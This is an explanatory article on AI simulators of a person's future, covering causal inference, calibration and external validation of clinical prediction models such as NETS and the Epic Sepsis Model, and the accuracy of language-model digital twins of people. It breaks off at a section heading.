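# Acting on simulated futures of a person when the simulator may be miscalibrated

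## What is a simulated future of a person, and who acts on one?

A simulated future of a person is a computed account of what would happen to that person after a particular action, such as starting a drug, having an operation or leaving a job. It may be a single probability, a picture of a tumour after treatment, a list of future hospital visits, or a few paragraphs of prose. The program that produces it, called a *simulator*, takes the person's present state and a possible action and predicts what would happen next. Mathematical models of hearts and tumours go back more than fifty years. Newer software runs a simulator once for each option a person has, then recommends the option whose result looks best.

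The person lives only one of those futures. If she takes the drug, nobody can observe how she would have done without it, so nothing that happens to her later can show whether the simulator's estimate for that future was right. People using chatbots on their own already act on such comparisons, and doctors may soon do so too.

### From a scan to a recommendation

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical World Model*, describe a system, MeWM, that runs the whole procedure for one treatment of liver cancer. In transarterial chemoembolization (TACE), a doctor threads a catheter into the artery that feeds the tumour, releases chemotherapy there and plugs the vessel. The doctor has to choose the drugs and the plugging materials. MeWM works through that choice in five steps:

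1. It starts from the patient's present state, a CT scan of the liver with the tumour outlined.
2. A general-purpose model that reads both images and text proposes drugs and materials. A second language model narrows the list, and clinical rules strike out dangerous combinations, such as two platinum-based drugs together.
3. For each remaining combination, an image generator draws the scan that would follow the treatment. It draws several, since a single one could mislead.
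4. Another network, which learned from survival data, turns each pair of scans, the real one before treatment and the simulated one after, into a risk score.
5. The system recommends the combination with the lowest risk.

The team sees MeWM as a second reader beside the doctor, who still decides.

Any such system is built around a probability distribution, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, write as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). It gives the chance of each possible next state, given the present state sₜ and the action aₜ. To look further ahead, the program feeds each simulated state back in as the new present, so any early error carries into later states. In the complete version of the loop, the doctor treats the patient, new measurements arrive, and the comparison starts again. Liu and colleagues find that version mainly in physical procedures, such as steering an ultrasound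 probe, where the effect of a movement is visible immediately. For the course of a disease, they call it closer to a target than to a clinical reality.

Suppose a patient with heart failure is about to leave hospital. An AI uses a simulator to compare ten care plans for her: usual care and nine alternatives that differ in drugs, check-ups and help at home. A good outcome means that she is alive a year later and has not returned to hospital. The simulator predicts a 70% chance of a good outcome under usual care, 78% under the best alternative, and less than 78% under each of the other eight. The AI therefore recommends the best alternative. Whether anyone should follow that recommendation depends on what the 70% and 78% represent.

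### "What will happen" and "what would happen if"

A forecast estimates what will happen to someone as things stand, while a simulation under an action estimates what would happen if somebody took that action. The two are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as a percentage.

British doctors use a calculator called QRISK to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from weight, blood pressure, smoking and other factors. According to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, national guidelines recommend that they consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for anyone whose risk is above 10%. To make that decision, the doctor needs to know the patient's risk *without* a statin. But some of the people in the records used to build such a calculator started treatment during the period studied, which lowers the estimate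 to the extent that the treatment worked. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) describes the general problem that a person can be rated low-risk because similar people in the past received a treatment that lowered their risk. A doctor who withholds the treatment because of that rating has mistaken the risk with treatment for the risk without it.

*From algorithms to action* explains that an ordinary prediction model estimates the chance of an outcome on the unstated assumption that doctors will keep making decisions as they always have. Once doctors change their decisions because of the model, that assumption fails, and the model's earlier accuracy doesn't show how patients will fare under the new decisions.

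The alternative is called prediction under intervention. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) writes the quantity to estimate as Pr(Tᵃ < τ | X), the probability that an event happens before time τ if a person with recorded characteristics X follows treatment strategy *a*. Without the superscript, the formula would be a forecast of the risk under whatever mixture of treatments people with those characteristics happened to get. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes randomised trials as the ideal source for estimates under intervention, with ordinary records as a substitute once analysts have adjusted for the differences between treated and untreated patients.

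A forecasting model can take the treatment as an input and still fail to simulate the treatment's effect. For example, it can learn from records that patients on a certain drug do well, when the true reason is that doctors reserved the drug for healthier patients. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separates these abilities into four levels: forecasting under usual care, simulating what follows a specified action, comparing actions for the same patient, and planning whole courses of action. Each step up, according to the paper, "adds assumptions that cannot be verified from predictive accuracy under observed care alone." The paper places MeWM at the third level. The AI with the ten plans is also at that level, so a good record of forecasting would not be enough to support its advice.

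### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write Y(a) for the outcome a person would have under action *a*. The heart patient has ten of these *potential outcomes*, one for each plan, and each is either good or bad. If she stays on usual care, her doctors will see Y(usual care). The other nine become *counterfactual outcomes*, which are the outcomes the same person would have had under actions that nobody took.

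The *individual effect* of switching is the difference between two of her own potential outcomes. Nobody can observe this difference, because only one of the outcomes will happen. The *average effect* is the mean difference among people like her, which a study can estimate by comparing groups. Suppose that both of the simulator's figures are exactly right, so that out of 100 such patients 70 do well under usual care and 78 under the new plan. The new plan might rescue eight people and harm none, or it might rescue 30 and harm 22 who would have been fine. Both possibilities produce the same two percentages, so comparing group rates can't show which is true or how the new plan would affect her.

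*CaMeWM* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more careful systems, a successor to MeWM for the same liver treatment. The system estimates how outcomes would be spread among patients with a comparable history, and the paper states that this does not identify the scan a given patient would have had under another regimen.

Even the average effect is hard to estimate from records because of *confounding*, which occurs when something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* gives the example of a drug that doctors prescribe only for mild illness. Patients who take it will do better than the rest even if it is useless. In the liver data, according to Gao and colleagues, tumour size and liver function affect both which regimen a patient gets and how long the patient lives. An analyst can adjust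 for such factors if the records contain them. Otherwise the estimate is wrong, and making the image generator more realistic does not fix it.

Adjustment also needs *overlap*, which means that people like this one received each of the compared actions often enough to learn from. If no one over 85 with failing kidneys was ever on the new plan, any estimate of how it would affect such a patient is an extrapolation. CaMeWM checks for overlap by estimating from the patient's history how likely doctors would have been to choose each regimen, and it excludes from the comparison any regimen whose probability is below 5%.

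*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 patients given a 70% chance of doing well will do well. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. If every probability from a well-calibrated model were halved, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but each probability would be half what it should be. This matters for the choice among ten plans because that choice depends on the difference between two probabilities for the same woman, which ranking her against other patients does not establish.

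A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. One example is "Switch whenever some plan is at least five points ahead of usual care." The habits of the doctors who produced the records are also a policy, even if no one wrote them down.

### The simulators of 2026

The most ambitious idea is the *digital twin*, a simulator fitted to one particular person. *Survey and perspective on verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of digital twins*, by Sel, Hawkins-Daarud and colleagues, uses the strict definition that the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in 2023. It requires a twin to mimic the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, make predictions, inform decisions, and be "dynamically updated with data from its physical counterpart". A heart model that a laboratory builds once from a scan and never updates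 doesn't meet this definition. In medicine, a twin has five parts: the model, the patient with the sensors and scanners that observe the body, a flow of data from patient to model, a flow of predictions back, and the people who work with it. Xinhua's *Spanish hospital to develop human digital twins to predict disease progression* (2026) reports that Vall d'Hebron in Barcelona has 11.7 million euros and three years to develop replicas of patients' organs. The clinical director of its radiology department expects them to show which treatment would work best for a given person.

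*Medical world models* take their name from robotics and game-playing AI, where a world model is a learned internal simulator that a machine uses to try out moves before making them. MeWM and CaMeWM are examples. Two reviews from 2026 find the field young. Liu and colleagues identify three abilities (representing the patient's state, modelling how it changes, and supporting a decision) and conclude that most systems have only some of them. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition. Most of the work they reviewed had been tried only on old records, on a single task, or before any clinical use. Separately, such models have had sobering results at hospitals that did not supply their data.

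Some well-known systems that generate whole medical futures are forecasters. Delphi-2M, trained on data from 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study, can generate up to twenty years of a person's possible illnesses, but it does not compare treatments. The UVA/Padova model of type 1 diabetes, a set of virtual patients, has a much narrower use. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted it in place of animal trials for early tests of automatic insulin control. Fan and colleagues point out that this required extensive validation against clinical data for that one purpose.

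Other simulators imitate what a person would say or choose. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each person's transcript, survey answers or both in its instructions and told it to imitate that person. Market researchers do much the same. The instructions in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) begin "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human", followed by the person's own answers. Researchers usually test these simulators by holding back some of a person's answers and checking whether the model can predict them, as *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes. One dataset for this purpose covers more than two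 thousand people, with 500 questions to build on and 88 to predict.

These are digital twins in a looser sense, since few take in new data as the person changes, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every one of them a lossy representation by design. A *user simulator* is similar. It is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to answer and act as a user would, in order to test an assistant before real people use it. For the ten plans, such a simulator might estimate whether the patient would keep to a demanding diet. How closely these imitations match the people they represent varies a great deal with the task.

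Some simulations let people talk with an AI-generated future self. *Future You* (2024) let users chat with an older version of themselves to reduce anxiety and strengthen their sense of connection to their future selves. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real decisions. Its 192 participants, aged 18 to 28, each named a choice they had not yet made, such as law school or medical school. Most then talked with one or more avatars of themselves thirty years older. Each avatar had an aged face and a cloned voice, and had "lived" one of the options. The paper calls these "simulations, not prophecies", though the conversations did shift some choices. That caution is warranted because the avatars' memories were based on the career, family and finances participants had earlier said they *hoped* to have in thirty years, with no record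 of how such choices had turned out for other people.

The most widely used simulator of personal futures is probably the general-purpose chatbot. When someone writes that she is thinking of leaving her job, the assistant might reply that she will likely feel relief at first and money worries by the spring. It has predicted a future from her current state and a possible action. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of a large sample of conversations, people asked what they should do, mostly about health, careers, relationships and money. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied people who ask chatbots for verdicts on their own lives, including predictions and outright decisions. In chat histories donated by 52 people, these requests grew as a share of each person's personal questions, but not as a share of all their messages.

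Nobody has validated these answers as simulations, and in their usual form nobody could, because the assistant seldom gives a checkable outcome, a date by which to check it, or a probability to compare with what happens. The assistant has also heard only one side of the story. Anthropic notes that transcripts do not show how people acted afterwards. Chatbot users usually receive the answers directly, whereas MeWM's output goes through a doctor before it affects the patient.

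### When eight points would justify a change

Comparing the heart patient's ten plans would be nearly straightforward if a trial had randomly assigned patients like her to the same plans, and all of them had kept to their plan and stayed in contact. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) notes that ordinary prediction from the trial's data could then be enough, without extra causal methods, but that such circumstances are rare. A simulator that learned from everyday records has to make up for the lack of random assignment, full adherence and complete follow-up.

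The 70% and the 78% would each have to be the probability if she followed that plan, unaffected by doctors' past habits of giving certain plans to certain patients. Enough people like her would have to have been on the new plan. Both figures would have to be closely calibrated for such people, at her hospital, this year. If the simulator is four points too low on usual care and four points too high on the alternative, both true figures are 74%. The alternative's lead would also have to be more than luck, because the AI picked the highest of nine alternatives, and a plan is more likely to rank highest if the simulator overestimates it.

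Her doctors can test some of this. They can count how many past patients on usual care with a predicted chance near 70% did well. To check the 78%, they have only the patients whom someone had a reason to put on the new plan, and perhaps very few of them. She would also have to be able to follow the new plan at home as the simulator assumed, taking the pills and keeping the visits. And a year alive and out of hospital would have to be what she wants most, enough that an extra eight chances in a hundred of getting it outweigh the side effects, the cost and the trouble of changing.

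## How well do models of patients hold up in new hospitals?

The heart patient's doctors can check the 70% by counting how many earlier patients with that prediction did well on usual care. In *external validation*, researchers do the same check on a larger scale, testing a finished model at hospitals that supplied none of its data. Most of the evidence so far concerns forecasting models, which are older and simpler than simulators that compare treatments. A simulator must also predict the outcome under usual care, which is the easier of its two figures to get right, so simulators will probably do no better in new hospitals than forecasting models have.

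### How researchers measure calibration

The basic tool is the *calibration curve*, which plots predicted risk (horizontal axis) against the share of patients at each predicted risk who had the event (vertical axis). A perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, the predicted risks are too high.

Two numbers summarise the curve, and both use odds in place of probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4. The *calibration intercept* is the number a that makes this equation fit the new patients best:

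log(actual odds) = a + log(predicted odds)

An intercept of 0 means that the predictions are right on average. If it is negative, they are too high, and multiplying the predicted odds by eᵃ corrects the average. The *calibration slope* is the number b in a slightly longer equation:

log(actual odds) = c + b × log(predicted odds)

A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error (c = 0), 75% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event, as do 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%. *External validation of inpatient neonatal mortality prediction models in high-mortality settings* (Tuti, Collins and colleagues, 2022) notes that slopes below 1 are common in validation studies and are consistent with *overfitting*, in which a model has learned chance patterns in its original data that do not recur elsewhere.

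None of this necessarily affects the AUC. Suppose three newborns have true risks of death of 1%, 3% and 6%, and a model doubles them to 2%, 6% and 12%. The ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but a hospital that transfers every baby with a risk above 5% would transfer two babies instead of one.

### A score for newborns in Kenya

Something close to this happened to the Neonatal Essential Treatment Score (NETS). Aluvaala, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction modelling of inpatient neonatal mortality in high-mortality settings*, built it from the records of 4,800 newborns at one large maternity hospital in Nairobi. It predicts death in hospital from a baby's sex and birth weight and from five treatments that a doctor may prescribe on admission: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, milk feeds, oxygen and the anticonvulsant phenobarbital. The team first tested the score on babies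 admitted to the same hospital over the next seven months. Tuti and colleagues later took it to 15 other Kenyan hospitals, with about 45,000 babies. (The *c-statistic* in the table is another name for the AUC.)

| Where the researchers tested NETS | c-statistic | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi hospital, the data used to build it | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
| Nairobi hospital, the next seven months | 0.89 | −0.72 | 0.76 |
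| 15 other hospitals | 0.78 | −1.11 | 0.47 |
| 15 other hospitals, after re-estimating the formula | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

Within the same hospital, the ranking was only slightly worse, but an intercept of −0.72 means that the actual odds of death were about half those predicted (e^−0.72 ≈ 0.49). In the other hospitals, the ranking was clearly worse and the actual odds were about a third of those predicted.

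The score predicted too many deaths in the other hospitals even though babies there died more often than in Nairobi (about 14% compared with 9%). About 10% of the babies in the other hospitals weighed less than 1.5 kg at birth, compared with 3% of the babies used to develop the original formula. That formula multiplied the odds of death by about 93 for a baby between 1 and 1.5 kg, relative to a baby of normal weight with the same treatments, but this estimate was based on only 115 babies in that weight range. When Tuti and colleagues re-estimated the formula with more data, the multiplier fell to about 14.

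NETS also depends on doctors' decisions. A baby's score goes up if a doctor orders antibiotics, so two doctors with different prescribing habits can get different risk estimates for the same baby. Aluvaala and colleagues suspected that turnover among junior doctors had contributed to the errors. A companion score uses signs of illness, such as convulsions and difficulty feeding, instead of treatments. It performed somewhat better in the 15 hospitals, with a c-statistic of 0.83 and a slope of 0.57. Tuti and colleagues suggest that doctors in different hospitals differ less in recognising such signs than in prescribing.

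Tuti and colleagues tried to repair the score with simple corrections, such as shifting all the predictions down, but these were not enough. They then re-estimated every term using later data from the Nairobi hospital and a statistical penalty on large multipliers, which removed nearly all of the average error. But when they left out each of the 16 hospitals in turn and tested a refitted version on it, the predicted risks were too high in six and too low in another six. An intercept near zero across many hospitals can therefore hide errors at individual hospitals that cancel out.

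For the heart patient, the harm depends on which of her figures is wrong. If both were off by as much as NETS was in Nairobi, the 70% would really be 53% and the new plan's 78% would be 63%, so the new plan would still be better. If only the new plan's figure were off, the comparison would be 70% against 63%, and the AI would have recommended the worse option.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to detect sepsis. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the first version on data from more than 400,000 patient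 encounters at three health systems.

Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model by the time Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an outside test of it in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the results as an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model therefore missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and 88 of every 100 patients it flagged did not have it.

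Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model was therefore trained to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, but a warning system is most useful for the cases they miss.

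The first version also used antibiotics as an input. A patient whose doctor has just ordered antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, but an alert at that point comes too late to be a warning, though it can still count as a correct prediction in a test on old records. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to that of US health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. The two sides had therefore measured different things. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but considered its measure less meaningful for patients.

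Epic objected to the study's alert threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false positives. It does reduce them, but the model would also have caught fewer than the 33% of cases it caught in the study. A higher threshold could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

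The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly in later tests at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window and a median warning time of zero minutes at two county emergency departments in Houston. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick patients. *Case mix*, the kinds of patients a hospital treats, can thus change a model's accuracy even when the model stays the same.

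### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single regression formula, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model at four health systems on 227,091 patient encounters. The study was prospective, so the team evaluated scores the model produced in real time after each hospital switched it on. For each health system, they found the score at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

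| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was better everywhere. The old one, which kept running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and at most 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

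The thresholds are the most troubling part of the table. A patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 might miss many of the cases it expected to catch. The AUC is also a poor guide to how often alerts are correct. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Emory or in Oregon. Sepsis was so rare at MetroHealth that false alarms outnumbered true ones, even though only a small share of patients without sepsis were flagged.

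Wong and colleagues offer several reasons for the variation. Patients who arrive with sepsis are easier to identify than patients who develop it in hospital after days of other illness. At Emory, more than 70% of the cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. The specialised hospitals in Michigan and Oregon also treat more complicated patients. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they get a blood count, and without one the model cannot give a reliable score during the first hour. The study had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases for that reason, so an AUC of 0.82 describes only the remaining 70%.

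All four systems had retrained the model on their own patients before using it, so the results are for a locally adapted model. The alerts were also live, and an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis requires both, so a false alarm could in principle become a recorded case. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because the rate of sepsis at each site stayed close to its earlier level.

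### One patient, hundreds of predictions

A patient who stays in hospital for several days gets hundreds of risk scores from a sepsis model. Researchers often reduce these to one score per stay, and Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much that choice can affect the results of an evaluation. They examined 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where the second version of Epic's sepsis model was running silently and no one had retrained it on local patients.

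The model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged once per stay, but only 0.62 when judged hourly on whether its recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

Counting each stay once makes the model look better in two ways. For a patient who developed sepsis, the method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and leaves out any earlier false alarms. A doctor cannot pick out those eight hours in advance, because she does not know when, or whether, sepsis will begin. For a patient without sepsis, the method takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, compared with almost a week for the typical stay with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm.

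Many hospitals let staff mute a patient's alerts for some hours after a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off false alarms early, and the mute silenced the alerts closer to onset.

The fall from 0.86 to 0.62 may be unusually large. In the four health systems that had retrained the model, AUCs were 0.75 to 0.85 when each prediction was judged separately over the next 12 hours. Those are lower than the figures per encounter, but still useful. Retraining may partly explain why they are higher than 0.62.

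Tuttle and colleagues also point out that the score is not a probability, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk. A hospital can still use the score for an alarm by choosing its own threshold. But an AI that weighs an eight-point benefit against side effects needs real probabilities.

### Simulators that generate whole trajectories

Epic's model forecasts one event, whereas a simulator of a hospital stay has to produce a sequence of test results and measurements, any of which can be wrong.

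In *EHRWorld*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to simulate patients, using about 110,000 stays from MIMIC-IV, a large database of records from one hospital in Boston. At each step, the simulator receives the orders a clinician placed. It generates results for any tests and adds any treatments to the patient's history, where they can influence later results.

The team tested the simulator on 579 stays of patients it had not trained on. In *next-step prediction*, the simulator works from the patient's real history and predicts only what comes next. In *full-trajectory prediction*, it works from its own earlier output, as it would have to when simulating a future. The largest version of EHRWorld predicted 80.6% of numerical results to within 25% of the real value in the next-step test and 71.6% in the full-trajectory test. For GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model without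 this training, the figures were 78.9% and 67.4%, so the gap between the models grew from 1.7 points to 4.2. EHRWorld's score for telling normal results from abnormal ones fell further, from 0.78 to 0.67 (F1, where 1 is perfect).

These results are probably better than a hospital would get at the bedside. The simulator started each stay with diagnoses that the team took from the discharge summary, which staff write at the end of a stay, when they know far more than they did on admission. The team also removed the 10% of stays with the most recorded events, where errors have the most room to build up. The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, so the experiment did not test EHRWorld at other hospitals.

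The team also didn't measure calibration. EHRWorld generates values, such as a chloride level, and the paper measures how close each value or label is to the real one. To get a probability from such a simulator, one would simulate the same patient's future many times and count how often an event occurs. Accurate single values don't show that an event occurring in 20% of simulated futures would occur in 20% of real patients.

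*ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. Its digital twin of intensive care patients takes in each new hour of a patient's record and forecasts up to 48 hours ahead, mainly for heart rate, breathing rate and two measures of blood oxygen. For each of these, it estimates the chance that the patient will cross the training patients' average, which doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. The team trained the twin on 140,473 stays from eICU, a database covering 208 US hospitals, and tested it on other patients from the same database.

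For forecasts 6 and 12 hours ahead, the average predicted risk was between 91% and 105% of the observed rate. For 24 and 48 hours it was 68% to 89%, so ICare-DT increasingly underestimated how often patients would cross the threshold. It did so even though it forecasts every time window directly from the real record, not from values it has simulated. Errors that accumulate from step to step are therefore only one reason to distrust long-range forecasts, such as the year-long ones the heart patient's simulator has to make.

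Li and colleagues then applied the twin to MIMIC-IV without retraining it. They compared it with a simple rule that requires no training: rank patients by their last measured value. On eICU, the twin had outperformed this rule in 11 of 12 comparisons. On MIMIC-IV, it did better in one of nine and worse in two, with no clear difference in the other six. Giving the twin more of a patient's record still improved its forecasts in eight of the nine, so some of what it had learned carried over.

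Part of the trouble was that the same label can refer to different measurements. In eICU, one of the oxygen channels mixes continuous readings from a bedside monitor with occasional blood tests. In MIMIC-IV it contains only the blood tests, and the team could not score that channel there. Their evidence from MIMIC-IV is mostly about ranking. They compared average forecasts with actual rates there for two events, death and leaving the unit, and both forecasts were too low, partly because of how the model counts those events. They write that the twin would need recalibration and a prospective test before clinical use.

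### How often anyone checks

Few models of patients get as much outside scrutiny as Epic's. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of AI models that predict outcomes for intensive care patients with sepsis. Only 27 studies included an external validation, three included a prospective test, and 38 reported any measure of calibration. The reviewers judged 45 to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of their data analysis.

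*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lei, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) covered 84 studies with 235 models and found 18 external validations. Developers who tested models on data from their own source reported AUCs as high as 0.99, while the average across the external validations was 0.79. Some of the external validations were also less independent than the term suggests, since 36 of the 84 studies built their models on versions of the MIMIC database and eight of the 18 external validations relied mainly on public databases such as MIMIC and eICU. Testing a model built on one of these databases against the other shows how it performs outside its original hospital, but not how it would perform in the hospital that wants to use it.

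Most of the studies also made it hard for others to run the test. Lei and colleagues found that 60 of them did not present the model in a usable form, and only four printed the equation. Among newborn scores, NETS was an exception. Its formula fits in a few lines, so researchers could apply it in 15 other hospitals and find that it was wrong. There is even less evidence for digital twins. Li and colleagues cite a review of 149 studies of human digital twins, of which two mentioned verification, validation and the measurement of uncertainty.

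## How well do simulated users match real people?

An AI could estimate whether the heart patient would keep to a new plan by having a language model answer questions as she would. Researchers can test this kind of simulator more directly than a model of a disease, because they can ask the real person the same questions and compare the answers. They have done so with thousands of people, mostly in opinion surveys and customer-service conversations, and seldom with patients.

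### How to build a twin from someone's answers

Most language-model twins need no special training, only a person's own answers in the model's instructions. Park and colleagues used interviews that ranged from people's life stories to their views on current issues, with transcripts averaging about 6,500 words. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires. Its 2,058 American participants spent about two and a half hours answering questions about personality, reasoning and money, among other topics.

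Both teams tested their twins on answers they had held back, and asked the same people those questions again at least two weeks later. People often change their answers, so we shouldn't expect a twin to match a person's answers much better than the person's own repeat answers do.

*Twin-2K-500* scores each simulated twin by how close its answers are to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 83%. On average, the twins scored 72%. When people answered the same questions again, they scored 82% against their own first answers, so the twins reached about 88% of human consistency. But random answers scored 59%, which is 72% of human consistency. The twins' average was therefore a little over halfway between the random score and the human one.

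Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. A model given only a person's demographics (age, gender, race and so on) matched 60.4% of their answers, barely more than the 59.3% matched by giving everyone the most common answer. Given the interview and the person's other survey answers, it matched 72.8%, so this extra material contained real information about individuals. People who retook the survey matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

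It did not help with choices that cost money. Participants also played games in which they decided, for real stakes, how much to share with someone else or whether to cooperate. The twins' predictions were no closer to those decisions than the group average would have been, however much the model had to go on. Whether a patient will keep to a diet probably has more in common with these games than with a survey question, since it concerns what she will do when doing it is costly. (Five of the authors have stakes in companies that simulate people. Both companies date from after the first analyses but before the latest revisions.)

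Toubia and colleagues found a mismatch between twins and people on medical questions in particular. They asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them, to avoid a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of the twins' answers were refusals. In another question, people judged a doctor's decision to operate more favourably if the operation had succeeded, while the twins' answers were favourable either way. The team thinks twins' answers may reflect more trust in the medical profession than people have. If so, an AI that relied on a twin would overestimate how readily the heart patient accepts her doctor's suggestions.

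### Why a larger study looks so much worse

Toubia and colleagues then gave the same kind of twin a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025). They invited the original participants back for 19 further studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and preregistered 164 outcomes. Many of the studies were new or unpublished, so their results were very unlikely to be in the language model's training data.

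| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Building the twins from 500 answers instead of 14 demographic facts barely improved their accuracy, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The correlation did improve, but at 0.20 it is still weak. Squared, it means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

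Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with the same demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while a model given everything they have said about themselves might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but the second pair of answers shows which person feels less in control. The difference between correlation and accuracy is much like the one between discrimination and calibration.

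Park and colleagues report far higher correlations, such as 0.86 for personality traits, partly because they compare answers within each person, checking whether her twin scores high and low on the same traits as she does. Peng and colleagues compare answers across people, checking for each question whether the people with high answers have twins with high answers.

Suppose two patients rate from 1 to 7 how willing they are to take a daily pill, give up salt and weigh themselves every morning. The first answers 6, 5 and 2, and the second 7, 3 and 1. A crude simulator gives 6, 4 and 2 for both. For each patient, the correlation across the three questions is above 0.95, because both mind taking a pill less than weighing themselves. But since the simulator gives both patients the same answers, it can't show which one is more willing to give up salt, and the correlation across patients counts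 as zero. Something similar happened in Park and colleagues' own data, where twins given only demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality, although their average error was no smaller than if the model had given everyone the group's average scores.

An AI that advises one patient needs to know how she differs from other people, so the correlation across people is more relevant. But the choice of measure can't explain all the differences between studies. *Synthetic Personalities* used the same measure as the Columbia group on twins of 500 people in a German household survey, and its best result was 0.59. Those twins filled in missing answers from the same survey, while the Columbia twins faced new situations. Twins seem to do better when someone has already asked the person about something similar, and a two-hour interview about work, family and politics may contain very little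 about salt. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and evidence for inferring it for about four in ten.

### Which distortions would mislead a patient

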